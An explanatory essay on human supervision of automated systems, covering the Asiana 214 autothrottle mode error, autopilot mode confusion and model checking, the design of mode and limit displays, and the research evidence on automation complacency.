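On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The weather was clear, but the radio signal that gives pilots vertical guidance to the runway was out of service, so the crew made a visual approach. The pilot flying was an experienced captain still in training on the 777. The captain monitoring him was supervising a trainee for the first time, and a relief first officer was observing.

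Asiana Airlines Flight 214 was well above its intended path five nautical miles from the runway. The pilot flying selected flight level change mode to descend faster, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). Less than a minute earlier, he had set the altitude to 3,000 feet in case of a missed approach. The aircraft was already below that altitude, so the automation began to climb. In *Lasting Impact*, Rosenkrans (2015) quotes William Bramble, one of the Board's investigators, as saying that the pilot had apparently forgotten the new altitude setting.

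The pilot noticed this automation surprise at once, disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Moving the levers put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to keep the selected speed, into a mode called HOLD, and none of the three pilots noticed the change.

In HOLD mode, the motors that move the thrust levers disengage, and the power stays at whatever level the pilot sets with the levers. Cox, who worked on the investigation for the Board, explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that Boeing added the mode for flexibility. On older aircraft, pilots had to switch off the autothrottle to change the power temporarily.

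*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) recounts a flight on which the autothrottle was in HOLD while the autopilot kept the selected speed by raising or lowering the nose. A few minutes later, the annunciator still showed HOLD in green, but the pilot had disconnected the autopilot, so only the crew could stop the aircraft from slowing down. The crew could not learn this from the HOLD indication alone. They had to read the autothrottle mode together with the state of the autopilot.

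The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle would resume control of the speed after he moved the levers. If it did not, he expected a feature that pilots call "wakeup" to protect him. Wakeup switches on the autothrottle when the aircraft flies too slowly, but not if the autothrottle is in HOLD.

The crew of Asiana flight 214 nearly restored automatic speed control by accident. The autothrottle returns to its speed mode if the autopilot is off and both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, are off at the same time. Asiana pilots had an informal practice of switching both flight directors off on a visual approach, then switching the monitoring pilot's back on. On flight 214, the two were never off together. If they had been, the autothrottle would have held the plane at its approach speed of 137 knots. According to NTSB slides, the 777's operating and training manuals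 did not mention the practice.

Instead, the engines stayed at idle for 70 seconds. At 500 feet, where crews normally judge whether an approach is stable, the aircraft was flying at exactly 137 knots, but only momentarily, because it was still slowing. A pilot who glanced at the airspeed then could have concluded that the autothrottle was working. But the descent rate was too high and the engines were still at idle, both of which should have led the crew to abandon the landing. When the monitoring pilot later said "It's low", the pilot flying apparently thought he meant the height and pulled the nose up, which slowed the aircraft further.

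The monitoring pilot advanced the levers 28 seconds after the speed fell below 137 knots. Cox finds this delay harder to explain than the misunderstanding, because the runway was in full view and the instruments showed the loss of speed and height. The mode error explains why the aircraft slowed, but only partly explains why three pilots let it slow. The Board attributed their poor monitoring of airspeed to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Expectation connects the mode error to the poor monitoring, since Bramble argues that people look less at something they believe the automation is controlling.

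The Board found that the probable cause was the crew's poor management of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, the inadequate monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to go around. It listed as contributing factors that the autothrottle and autopilot were complex and that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described them inadequately, which made a mode error more likely. The Board called for both a less complex design and better training.

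The Board's recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, went further on training than on design. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the FAA to require improved 777 training on autothrottle modes and a demonstration of when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed. It also requested a special review of how the 777 controls airspeed, but only to develop guidance on making such systems more intuitive. None of the recommendations to the FAA would have required Boeing to change HOLD.

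Many other 777 pilots whom investigators interviewed did not know that the autothrottle could become dormant in this way. Boeing's manual was unclear, Asiana's training slides omitted the exception, and its simulator exercise on wakeup did not show how HOLD could prevent it. One Asiana instructor had encountered the problem in flight and warned his students about it in class, including the pilot who later flew the accident approach. The warning was evidently not enough for that pilot, who had only 33.5 hours of supervised airline flying on the 777.

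### The "kill the capture" error

Pilots can also make a mode error during an ordinary climb, even when their belief about the automation is nearly right. Rushby analyses an example from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer, who reported the case, called it "kill the capture".

Air traffic control cleared the crew to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set 5,000 feet, which armed the autopilot's altitude capture, the function that stops a climb at the chosen altitude. He chose a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute and, at 4,000 feet, switched to a mode that climbs at a constant airspeed. Three seconds later, the autopilot began to level off and, in doing so, disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. This cancelled the levelling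 off and left nothing to stop the climb at 5,000 feet. As the aircraft passed that altitude, he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

In simplified form, the autopilot has four states:

- open climb, in which it climbs with no altitude limit
- limited climb, in which it climbs with the capture armed
- levelling off, in which it flies a smooth curve to the set altitude, with the capture no longer armed
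- holding, in which it stays at that altitude

Four inputs matter here: the pilot arms the capture, the pilot changes the climb setting (by choosing another climb mode or adjusting its value), the aircraft comes near the set altitude, and the aircraft reaches it. A pilot could plausibly have a simpler model with no levelling-off state, in which the climb setting determines how the aircraft climbs and the capture determines where it stops. A pilot with this model would expect the capture to stay armed until the aircraft gets there.

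```
AUTOPILOT

OPEN CLIMB --- arm capture ---> LIMITED CLIMB
    ^                                |
    |                           near altitude
    |                                |
    |                                v
    +--- change climb setting --- LEVELLING OFF
                                     |
                                 at altitude
                                     |
                                     v
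                                  HOLDING

PILOT'S MODEL

OPEN CLIMB --- arm capture ---> LIMITED CLIMB
                                     |
                                 at altitude
                                     |
                                     v
                                  HOLDING
```

In an open or limited climb, changing the climb setting leaves both the autopilot and the model in the same state as before. The two can be run side by side on the captain's flight:

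| Input | Autopilot | Pilot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Captain sets 5,000 feet, arming the capture | Limited climb | Limited climb |
| Captain switches to the airspeed climb mode | Limited climb | Limited climb |
| Aircraft comes near 5,000 feet | Levelling off | Limited climb |
| Captain turns the vertical speed wheel | Open climb | Limited climb |

The states have different names after the third input, but this is not yet a problem because the aircraft will stop at 5,000 feet in either case. Rushby treats the model as accurate if the pilot expects a limit exactly when the autopilot either has the capture armed or is levelling off. This condition failed when the captain turned the wheel. He still expected the aircraft to stop, but the autopilot neither had the capture armed nor was levelling off.

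All the mechanisms described earlier contributed. The autopilot changed state without a command, and in the new state the wheel had a different effect, which the captain apparently did not expect. The capture display went blank, as it would have in a normal level-off. Nobody could have read that display and stopped turning the wheel within a tenth of a second. After that, the remaining climb of roughly 900 feet would have taken about 14 seconds at the new rate, with the display still blank. Even the captain's diagnosis was wrong, because the capture had armed and his own input had cancelled its effect.

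### Checking a design for mode confusion

A computer can search for such mismatches before anyone flies the aircraft. In model checking, an analyst describes the system as a set of states and rules, and a program explores every combination of states the rules can produce. Rushby wrote the pilot's mental model in the same form, ran it alongside a model of the autopilot, and had the program report any sequence that made the two differ. It found the "kill the capture" sequence in 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the time.

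Nancy Leveson and Palmer had already found the problem by hand. They searched a description of the autopilot for features that often cause mode errors, including mode changes without a direct command. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude, but warned that this could have side effects. When Rushby checked the repair, he found that a pilot who pressed altitude hold during the climb would now disarm the capture without expecting to. He reversed that part of the repair and ran the program again, which showed that pressing the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off would disarm the capture, but the aircraft would level off anyway. After he made the autopilot ignore the button in that state, the program detected no more mismatches.

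Trying each change took minutes, a practical advantage over simulator trials with pilots. The program also covers every possible sequence, while simulator trials cover only a small fraction, but it uses a very crude model of a pilot instead of real pilots. Rushby's example was tiny, and he did not know whether it accurately represented the real autopilot.

The same approach can test displays. Rushby notes that Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann had described an autopilot then in use whose displays did not give pilots enough information to predict the effects of certain actions. Pilots cannot fix that by paying closer attention to the displays.

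Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the capture could become wrong at any time. In the repaired design, a light showing whether the capture was armed prevented every surprise, as long as the pilot looked at it before each action. The 2007 eye-tracking results suggest that real pilots often would not look. The method also leaves out the effort of recalling the right model and the demands on a pilot's attention. This version leaves out time as well, so the program would have reported the same mismatch if the captain had had a minute to notice the change instead of a tenth of a second.

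An analyst also needs a model of what the pilot believes, which Rushby suggests taking from training material or from another aircraft type that pilots have flown. Either might have been useful on the 777. The pilot flying at San Francisco had previously been an Airbus A320 captain, and a model based on Asiana's training slides would have included an autothrottle that always switched itself on at low speed. Comparing that model with the real system would have revealed the exception in HOLD mode. But US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the autothrottle's behaviour before the crash, as Lowy and Mendoza (2014) reported for the Associated Press, and Asiana's own instructor had encountered it in flight, so a formal check would mostly have confirmed a problem they already knew about.

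## What should an interface tell operators about automated modes?

On Asiana flight 214, the mode display correctly read HOLD, but the crew could not tell from that alone that nothing was controlling the aircraft's speed. A mode name is the minimum an interface can show, and it helps only operators who remember what the mode does.

### Why on/off status is not enough

In 1985, the autopilot on China Airlines flight 006, a 747, masked a failing engine. The crew needed a prominent indication of how much correction the autopilot was applying and how much more it could apply. An indicator that showed only whether the autopilot was on would have been correct throughout but would not have given them this information.

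Suppose an autopilot can turn the control wheel by up to 20 degrees and is now using 4 to keep the wings level. If the correction grows by 2 degrees a minute, an "on" light will look the same for eight minutes, and then the autopilot will have nothing left. A gauge that read 4, then 6, then 8 degrees out of 20 would reveal the trend within two minutes. It would also let the crew, or the computer, estimate the time remaining:

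time left = (limit − present correction) ÷ rate of increase

At 10 degrees, that gives (20 − 10) ÷ 2, or five minutes. The FAA's 2003 human factors standard recommends basing early warnings on how long the user needs to adjust to the extra work. A crew that needs two minutes should therefore get the warning by the time the correction reaches 16 degrees. The formula assumes a steady trend, so it doesn't help with a sudden failure.

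Status displays can also fail without looking any different. *Human Sergeants, Robot Soldiers*, Barnett and Holmquist's paper on what the US Army could learn from cockpit automation, describes infrequently updated displays that leave the last values on the screen when they fail. Pilots may not notice the failure until the values are obviously wrong. The FAA standard recommends that automation that runs for long periods without incident give some sign that it is still monitoring, which an unchanging green light does not do.

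### What to show

Operators supervising an automated mode need five kinds of information:

1. the active mode and its goal
2. what triggered the last mode change and what will trigger the next
3. what the automation will not do in this mode
4. how hard the automation is working and how near it is to its limits
5. how to take over, and what happens when they do

The goal matters because different modes can look alike for a while. The 757 crew in the previous examples would have learned more from "Descending to 6,100 feet, ignoring height restrictions" than from "flight level change." Showing what the automation is acting on also helps. *Detection of new in-path targets by drivers* compares three interfaces for a cruise control that can follow traffic to a stop, and reports that all three supported awareness of the mode, but only one, which resembled a radar screen, supported awareness of where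 the tracked vehicle was. A driver can know that the car is in its following mode and still be wrong about which vehicle it is following.

An operator who sees a new mode without its cause cannot easily tell a routine change from a response to a fault. Knowing the condition for the next change lets the operator notice if that change does not happen. In the "kill the capture" case, a message that no level-off was pending would have given the captain about 14 seconds' notice.

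Operators have particular trouble discovering what a mode will not do, because an omission has no visible effect until the missing function is needed. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, studied owners of cars with adaptive cruise control and found that only two participants understood that their system did not detect stopped vehicles. An interface cannot list everything a machine does not do, so designers should show the omissions that operators are likely to misunderstand and that could cause harm before anyone notices, such as the missing low-speed protection in HOLD.

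Operators need a comparison to interpret a figure for the automation's effort. An autopilot using 60% of its authority may be normal on a rough day, but alarming if it was using 20% ten minutes ago. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recommend showing current data against past and expected values. They give the example of a marathon runner whose normal resting heart rate is low enough to set off hospital alarms. They based their advice on a review of 120 articles, not an experiment on operators, and revised it after designers and human factors practitioners tried it out.

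Taking over also involves more than switching the automation off. By taking over the thrust levers, the pilot of flight 214 put the autothrottle into a mode he did not expect. An operator who disconnects an autopilot that is holding a large correction has to supply that correction at once. The interface should therefore show which control to use, which functions will stop and what the operator will have to hold or correct immediately.

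### A continuous display of limits

Adaptive cruise control can brake only so hard, a limit much like the autopilot's. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, tested a display that showed this limit continuously. Their simulated cruise control, modelled on a 2004 Mercedes-Benz system, could brake at up to 0.28 g, a third of the car's braking power. If the car ahead braked much harder than that, the gap closed until the driver intervened.

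The display drew the relationship between the two cars as a single shape, whose appearance depended on three quantities:

- Time headway, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed, determined how high the shape sat on the screen. It sank as the headway shrank.
- Time to collision, which is the distance divided by the difference between the two speeds, determined how tall it was. It grew as the time ran down.
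- Closing speed, which is the driver's speed minus that of the car ahead, determined how wide it was.

For example, a driver at 25 metres per second who is 37.5 metres behind another car has a headway of 1.5 seconds. If the car ahead slows to 20 metres per second, the closing speed is 5 metres per second and the time to collision is 7.5 seconds. The shape on the screen would widen and stretch, then sink as the gap narrowed.

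When the driver was gaining on the car ahead or matching its speed, the shape was a triangle like a give-way sign. It became a trapezoid when the car ahead pulled away. Dashed lines marked the cruise control's braking limit, so drivers could see the shape approaching the limit. In rain, which weakened the simulated radar, the shape faded from yellow to grey. It froze when the radar lost the car ahead.

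Twenty-four drivers each made four 20-minute drives, two of them with the cruise control available. Seppelt and Lee gave only some drivers the display. They told these drivers that the shape conveyed speed and distance but did not explain the dashed lines. Each drive with cruise control included 44 points at which the system would fall short if it was on, some barely perceptible and others plainly dangerous.

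In heavy traffic, drivers with the display braked more often and sooner. Drivers without it reacted more slowly as the failures became more severe, while those with it reacted at a consistent speed. The drivers without the display had five collisions and the others had none. Seppelt and Lee report a p-value of 0.025 for the collisions, but their test is unreliable with so few events and ignores that one driver may have had several. An exact test of this split gives about 0.06 even if every collision was independent. The braking results are stronger evidence because they are based on many more events.

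The display had no significant effect in rain, but drivers mostly avoided the cruise control in those conditions. That left only 46 brake responses to analyse, so the result is little evidence of whether fading colours work. Seppelt and Lee also compared their display with no display, because the icons in production cars showed mainly fixed settings. The frequency of failures is a larger concern. A driver whose cruise control falls short dozens of times in 20 minutes has good reason to watch a display of its limits, but someone who meets the limit once a year may not.

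*Enhancing Driver Car Following Performance with a Distance and Acceleration Display* offers some evidence that a continuous display can help drivers without distracting them much. Drivers followed the car ahead better with the display, and on a ten-point scale their average agreement was 4.0 that it was distracting and 2.9 that it gave too much information. People are not always good judges of their own distraction, though, and some designers prefer to show information only when the automation fails, because a constantly moving picture may distract people from the road. Jalaeian and colleagues sensibly suggest permanent, continuous displays for complex and uncertain situations and icons or pop-ups for simple ones. By that rule, a car should show its braking margin continuously but can use an icon for an unfastened seat belt.

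### Cues that operators notice

A continuous display helps only people who look at it, and airline pilots often fail to look at the mode annunciator. Nikolic and Sarter (2001), in *Peripheral visual feedback*, tried to get pilots' attention through their peripheral vision, which is sensitive to movement and changes in brightness. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* describes that experiment and a companion study that she and Sklar published in 1999.

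Instructor pilots flew a desktop simulator of a modern airliner. While flying, they had to detect mode changes they had not commanded and other events, such as nearby traffic. Their other work ranged from almost nothing, with the autopilot on, to managing the automation. In the first study, some pilots had the usual annunciator, some had a more conspicuous version, and some had a strip across the bottom of both monitors. Both new displays led to higher detection rates and faster responses, and neither interfered with other visual tasks more than the usual annunciator did.

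The pilots still missed many changes. A follow-up study by Orr, Nikolic and Sarter found a likely reason. People detect such cues less often against a moving background of similar colours, which modern flight decks usually have.

Sklar and Sarter used touch instead. Their pilots wore small vibrating devices on the wrist, and a buzz on the inner or outer side indicated one of two kinds of mode change. The pilots detected nearly every change, even when they were busiest. They misinterpreted 7 of the 168 changes they received by touch, or about 4%, compared with 1 of 576 with the peripheral visual cues, which used colour to distinguish the two kinds. Pilots therefore noticed changes more reliably by touch but identified them slightly less accurately. The buzzes also distinguished only two kinds of change, so in an aircraft with about 25 modes, a pilot who felt one would still need to read the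 display.

More conspicuous cues can interfere with an operator's main task. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* compared five ways of drawing a controller's attention to an aircraft on a large screen. Movement worked better than colour, even animated colour. Controllers sometimes missed notifications, but they missed none with the three designs that used a pulsating box, concentric circles or a change in the opacity of the background. The circles and the changing background were intrusive and impaired the controllers' main task, so the pulsating box was the best of the five.

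An interface can also signal a mode change where pilots already look. *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) describes a trial with 20 participants of a green border around the value that the change affects, such as the airspeed when the new mode controls airspeed. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (2009), which combines 35 simulator studies of how well pilots detect very rare events, supports the idea, because an event's location had a large effect on how often pilots missed it.

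Whether pilots expected a mode change also affected whether they noticed it. This is a reason for caution about the experiments with peripheral and wrist cues, because detecting mode changes was part of the pilots' assigned task. A crew on an ordinary night flight would not be watching for mode changes and would probably miss more of them.

### Vibration and self-rated awareness

A more recent experiment with touch produced promising scores that are hard to interpret. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, asked 18 people to supervise a simulated driverless car and a simulated drone. Up to three other vehicles converged on the car or drone, and participants had to report how many there were, where they were and in what order they came. They used camera views alone, a vibrating vest that indicated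 each hazard's direction while the screens were off, or both the views and the vest.

After each trial, participants rated their own situation awareness on a questionnaire. The score adds their ratings of how well they understood the situation and how much attention they had available, then subtracts their rating of how demanding the situation was.

| Average awareness score | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
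|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 21.28 | 23.69 | 25.45 |
| Drone | 15.98 | 21.52 | 21.52 |

Both vest conditions scored significantly higher than screens alone, and participants did not report a significantly higher workload. (The paper's text gives 23.69 for the car with both, but the component ratings support 25.45.)

Oddly, participants rated their awareness higher with the screens off than with four camera views. The scoring partly explains this. Going by the average ratings in the drone scenario, about three-fifths of the gain from the vest alone came from participants finding the task less demanding. Only the vest and screens together significantly improved how well people thought they understood the situation. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which scores on this questionnaire matched operators' confidence more closely than their results on a test of what they knew.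 Participants reported the hazards aloud, but the study's outcome measures do not include the accuracy of those reports. A designer who relied on such ratings could choose the interface that makes operators feel best informed, even if another would inform them better.

The study also provides little evidence about noticing mode changes, because the vest signalled hazards, each trial lasted well under a minute excluding questionnaires, and a sound announced the start of every hazard in all conditions. Eighteen students and research staff were too few to establish whether the vest helped more with the drone than with the car. Wang and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that provide better evidence for touch. In one, adding touch improved performance most when workload was high. In the other, touch worked better than visual signals for prompting drivers to take over during visually demanding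 tasks.

### Is poor feedback the whole problem?

Norman concluded from flight 006 that people were blaming automation for a fault in its feedback. If he was right, better feedback should improve supervision even when the automation stays the same. The experiments on peripheral and wrist cues support this prediction, since they varied only the cues and kept the simulated aircraft's behavior the same. In *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display*, Vakil (1996) reviewed incident reports to NASA's safety reporting system and also found a lack of feedback, in this case about automation that controls an aircraft's vertical path. He inferred that more feedback could prevent many of the incidents, although the reports alone could not prove it.

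Norman's argument also implies that supervisors with good feedback should notice failures about as well as people who operate the system by hand. But manual operators did better in the experiment by Wickens and Kessel, which the FAA standard cites in recommending that users take an active part in control. This result could still fit Norman's argument, because manual operators also get feedback from feeling how the controls respond, though a screen may be unable to replace that feedback.

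Seppelt and Lee's display helped drivers keep a steady distance even when they were driving by hand, so part of its benefit came from better information about the car ahead and did not depend on automation.

If every signal that operators miss counts as poor feedback, no accident could count as evidence against Norman's argument. On flight 006, for example, the autopilot moved the control wheel in front of the pilots, and they missed it. Norman's narrower claim, that designers can often make supervision safer without removing any automation, is well supported. But the evidence does not show that good feedback makes any amount of automation harmless.

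### What the standards require

The FAA's 2003 standard covers most of the five kinds of information, requiring some ("shall") and recommending others ("should").

| Information | FAA human factors standard, 2003 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Active mode | Make the identity and status of modes clear when functions differ between them | Should |
| Goal | Give feedback on the automation's actions and their purpose | Should |
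| Mode interactions | Alert users to the implications, especially hazardous ones | Should |
| Effort and limits | Let users monitor the automation, with status and trend information as needed | Shall |
| Failures | Inform users of declining performance, potential failures and malfunctions | Shall |
| Taking over | Allow manual control if the automation fails | Shall |
| Overriding | Let users override the automation unless there is no time for them to decide | Should |

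The requirements therefore concentrate on failing automation, while most of the rules on modes are recommendations. The autothrottle on flight 214 had not failed, and the rule on mode interactions, which fits that accident best, is a recommendation. The standard's section on modes has no rule about showing what caused the last mode change or what will cause the next one.

The standard recommends having fewer modes, which avoids the display problem, and keeping common features consistent between them. Its example is STARS, an air traffic control system whose original normal and emergency service levels had different interfaces. Controllers would have had to learn two ways of using the mouse and two sets of status codes, and human factors specialists recommended making them identical.

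The US military's standard is firmer about status. The 2012 edition, MIL-STD-1472G (*MIL STD- Design Criteria Standard, Human Engineering*), requires that users have information about operational modes at all times, "either automatically or by request as needed". A designer could meet this by showing the mode on a page that operators have to open. That would not have helped the Patriot tactical director in 2003, who did not have the automatic mode in mind and so had no reason to look it up. The same clause requires a perceptible response to every input. A button that lights up satisfies this, although the light shows only that the computer registered the press.

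The FAA standard took several rules from NUREG-0700, a set of guidelines for nuclear control rooms. Two of these rules are to keep interfaces consistent and to identify which alarm in a series came first. The first alarm can point to the original fault, while the latest may only be a consequence of it.

### Redesigning a mode indicator

At a hypothetical control station, one operator supervises a small surveillance drone. In loiter mode, the drone circles a chosen point and adjusts its throttle to cope with the wind. It flies home by itself if the battery falls to 30% or it loses the radio link for 20 seconds. It does not avoid other aircraft. The station currently indicates this mode with a green box that reads "LTR" in the top corner of the screen.

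A redesigned indicator could show the following:

| Information | Text on the new indicator |
|---|---|
| Mode and goal | LOITER: circling the bridge at 120 m |
| Last change | 14:06, automatic: end of planned route |
| Next change | RETURN HOME at 30% battery, in about 11 min, or after 20 s without radio link |
| Will not do | Does not avoid other aircraft |
| Effort | Throttle 78% of maximum (60% ten minutes ago) |
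| Taking over | Move the stick: circling stops, drone holds height until you steer |

The throttle figure would appear as a bar with a mark at the maximum, so that the operator could judge the margin at a glance. The indicator would sit at the edge of the video, where the operator is already looking. After a change that the operator did not command, the indicator's outline would pulsate and a wristband would vibrate. Commanded changes would cause no vibration, so that it is reserved for surprises. If data stopped arriving, the text would turn grey and show the age of the last update.

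Suppose the wind has been rising for ten minutes. The old indicator still shows "LTR" in green, as it will until the drone begins to drift away from the bridge. The new one shows that the throttle has risen by 18 percentage points in that time. At that rate, the throttle will reach its maximum in about 12 minutes. The drone is due to turn for home only about a minute before then and may struggle to get there if home lies upwind, so the operator has good reason to bring it back now.

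Six lines may be too many for someone supervising several drones. Operators are most likely to stop noticing the warning about other aircraft, since it never changes while the drone loiters. The station might therefore display it prominently only when the drone enters the mode and when another aircraft is near. A trial of the redesign should include mode changes that operators have not been told to expect, and should measure what they notice and do as well as how well informed they feel.

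## What is complacency, and how good is the evidence for it?

A pilot can fail to look at a clear mode display in plain view. Investigators often call this complacency, but they mean different things by the word. NASA's safety reporting system defines it as "self-satisfaction", a state of mind that may make people less vigilant because they wrongly assume all is well. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, in an experiment on training, define it as an inability to detect an automation malfunction, which is an outcome. Complacency can also mean a behaviour, checking the automation too little, but most experiments measured only the outcome.

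### The 1993 experiment

The best-known evidence comes from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. In two experiments, 40 people worked on a simplified PC flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a target centred, moved fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and supervised a computer that monitored four gauges for malfunctions.

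*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of the two experiments, which had 24 participants. Each completed four 30-minute sessions, divided into ten-minute blocks. In every block, 16 malfunctions shifted a gauge's pointer away from its normal position. If the computer detected the shift, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. If the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault cleared by itself.

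For some participants the computer was equally reliable throughout, and for others its reliability changed every ten minutes.

| Group | Malfunctions the computer caught, out of 16 | Left for the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 9 and 14 in alternate blocks | 7 and 2 in alternate blocks |

The researchers expected that people whose automation was equally reliable in every block would settle early on a fixed view of the computer and stop questioning it. The results supported this expectation. After the fourth block, participants with variable automation were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions that the computer missed, while the detection rate for those with constant automation stayed low. The difference was statistically significant in every block except the first. When the computer stopped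 detecting malfunctions in the last 20 minutes, participants who had worked with constant automation improved but did not catch up with the others.

When people only had to supervise the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. So the gauges were not too hard to read, and watching them for half an hour was not in itself too tedious. People missed failures when they also had other work to do.

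It is less clear that participants missed failures because they trusted a reliable computer. Those whose computer missed seven malfunctions in every block did no better than those whose computer missed two, although they had far more reason to doubt it. But the experiment had 24 people across four reliability schedules, so a modest difference between these two groups could easily have gone undetected. The experimenters warned participants that the computer was not completely reliable and asked them to supervise it, but also told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel, so anyone who neglected the gauges was partly following instructions. The instructions cannot explain differences between groups, since everyone received the same ones.

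People with variable automation caught many more failures than those with constant automation, without doing significantly worse at the other two tasks. This is the best evidence that people with constant automation checked too little, because it suggests they could have checked more with little harm to their other work. But the researchers inferred this from the scores and did not record where anyone looked.

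The computer in this experiment also failed far more often than most operational equipment does. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) came closer to real conditions in two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays. They also tested whether people could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. People monitored the displays much less well when the automation was realistically reliable, and their monitoring got worse as they gained experience with the system.

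### An account based on attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this research and concluded that attention plays a central part in both complacency and automation bias. An operator with several tasks shifts attention from the automated task to the manual ones. While nothing goes wrong, the shift seems justified, so it tends to grow. A failure that the operator notices can reverse it. How far attention shifts depends on the person, the workload and the automation.

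Some of this shift is the purpose of automation. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people responded faster to the gauges when a computer took over the joystick or fuel task. They could give the gauges more attention because they gave the automated task less. Afterwards they recalled at most half of the small deviations the experimenters had built into the automated tasks.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They were more pessimistic about automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. They wrote that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. But these could still reduce the bias, and practice that includes automation failures may help more than practice in which everything works. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review for the research organisation MITRE,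 describes an experiment by Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid throughout a period when it was failing. Those pilots could see evidence of the failures, so the result is more relevant to automation bias than to checking.

Incident reports also suggest that competing tasks interfere with monitoring. Gawron summarises a study by Jones and Endsley of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992. Failure to monitor was the most common error of situation awareness, and the most frequent reason for it was distraction by another task, ahead of over-reliance on automation. In the 1972 Eastern Air Lines crash near Miami, for example, the crew were occupied with a landing-gear light and did not notice the aircraft descending. Incident reports have their own bias, because pilots may find it easier to admit being busy than trusting the automation too much.

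The attention account explains well why people missed failures only when they had other tasks. It explains the results for participants with variable automation less well. If the gauges competed with the joystick and fuel tasks for attention, these participants should have done somewhat worse on those tasks because they detected more failures, but they did not do significantly worse. People may have had attention to spare, or the scores may have varied too much between individuals to show the difference.

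### How much checking is enough?

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people monitor machines, argued that a missed failure does not prove that the operator checked too little. He made this argument with Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2000 and alone in 2003. An operator watching several instruments cannot look at all of them all the time, so even one who follows the best possible schedule for checking them will miss some faults. To demonstrate complacency, a researcher has to work out that schedule and show that the operator checked less often than it requires.

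A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the automation has failed, d is the chance that the check would reveal the failure, L is the loss that the operator would then avoid, and c is the cost of the check, including the attention it takes from other work.

Suppose an operator looks after several units in a chemical plant, one of which has an automatic level controller that fails silently once in 1,000 hours on average. If the controller has failed, a check reveals it nine times out of ten, and catching the failure saves £20,000. Each check takes attention away from the other units, which costs £6. The longer the operator goes without checking, the more likely it is that the controller has failed since the last check.

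| Time since the last look | Chance of a failure since then | Expected saving from a look | Worth £6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.4% | £72 | Yes |
| 1 hour | 0.1% | £18 | Yes |
| 20 minutes | 0.033% | £6 | Break-even |
| 5 minutes | 0.0083% | £1.50 | No |

This operator should not look more often than every 20 minutes. If engineers make the controller ten times as reliable, the break-even interval rises to 3 hours and 20 minutes. Looking less often is then the right response, though a supervisor who remembers three looks an hour might think the operator had become careless.

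The table assumes that a failed controller does no harm until somebody has had a chance to find it. Suppose instead that all the damage occurs ten minutes after the failure. A look then helps only if the controller failed within the last ten minutes. The chance of that is one in 6,000, so the expected saving is at most £3, less than the £6 a look costs. An operator who followed the rule perfectly would never look and would miss every failure. The plant would need an alarm or a different controller, because telling the operator to be more diligent would only waste attention. But if £2 million were at stake, the same look would be worth £300, and an operator who rarely looked would be checking far too little.

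The rule also shows how an operator can become complacent without being lazy. Operators rarely know p, so they estimate it from experience, which is a poor guide to rare events. If a controller fails once in 1,000 hours, an operator has a 61% chance of seeing no failure in the first 500. With a controller ten times as reliable, the chance is 95%. Five hundred hours without a failure therefore do little to distinguish the two, and an operator who takes them as proof that the controller is the more reliable one will look too rarely. An operator who underestimates L, for instance because the loss falls on somebody else, will also look too rarely.

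Moray's objection applies to the 1993 experiment. Each fault lasted only ten seconds, so a participant who looked at the gauges every 30 seconds would have caught at most a third of them. Whether 30 seconds is too long depends on how much detecting a fault was worth compared with a moment's inattention to the joystick. The 1992 report mentions no points or payments that would show this. The participants' good scores on the other tasks with variable automation suggest that checking the gauges did those tasks little harm, but don't establish how often participants should have looked.

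### Studies that measured checking

To meet Moray's objection, a study has to record eye movements or the information that people call up, and compare the record with a standard. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, developed such a standard for a flight simulation with one automated task. Their model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks. When they applied it to data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation had the monitoring strategy with the higher penalty, but that strategy became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this improvement inconsistent with complacency, which should make monitoring worse as people settle in.

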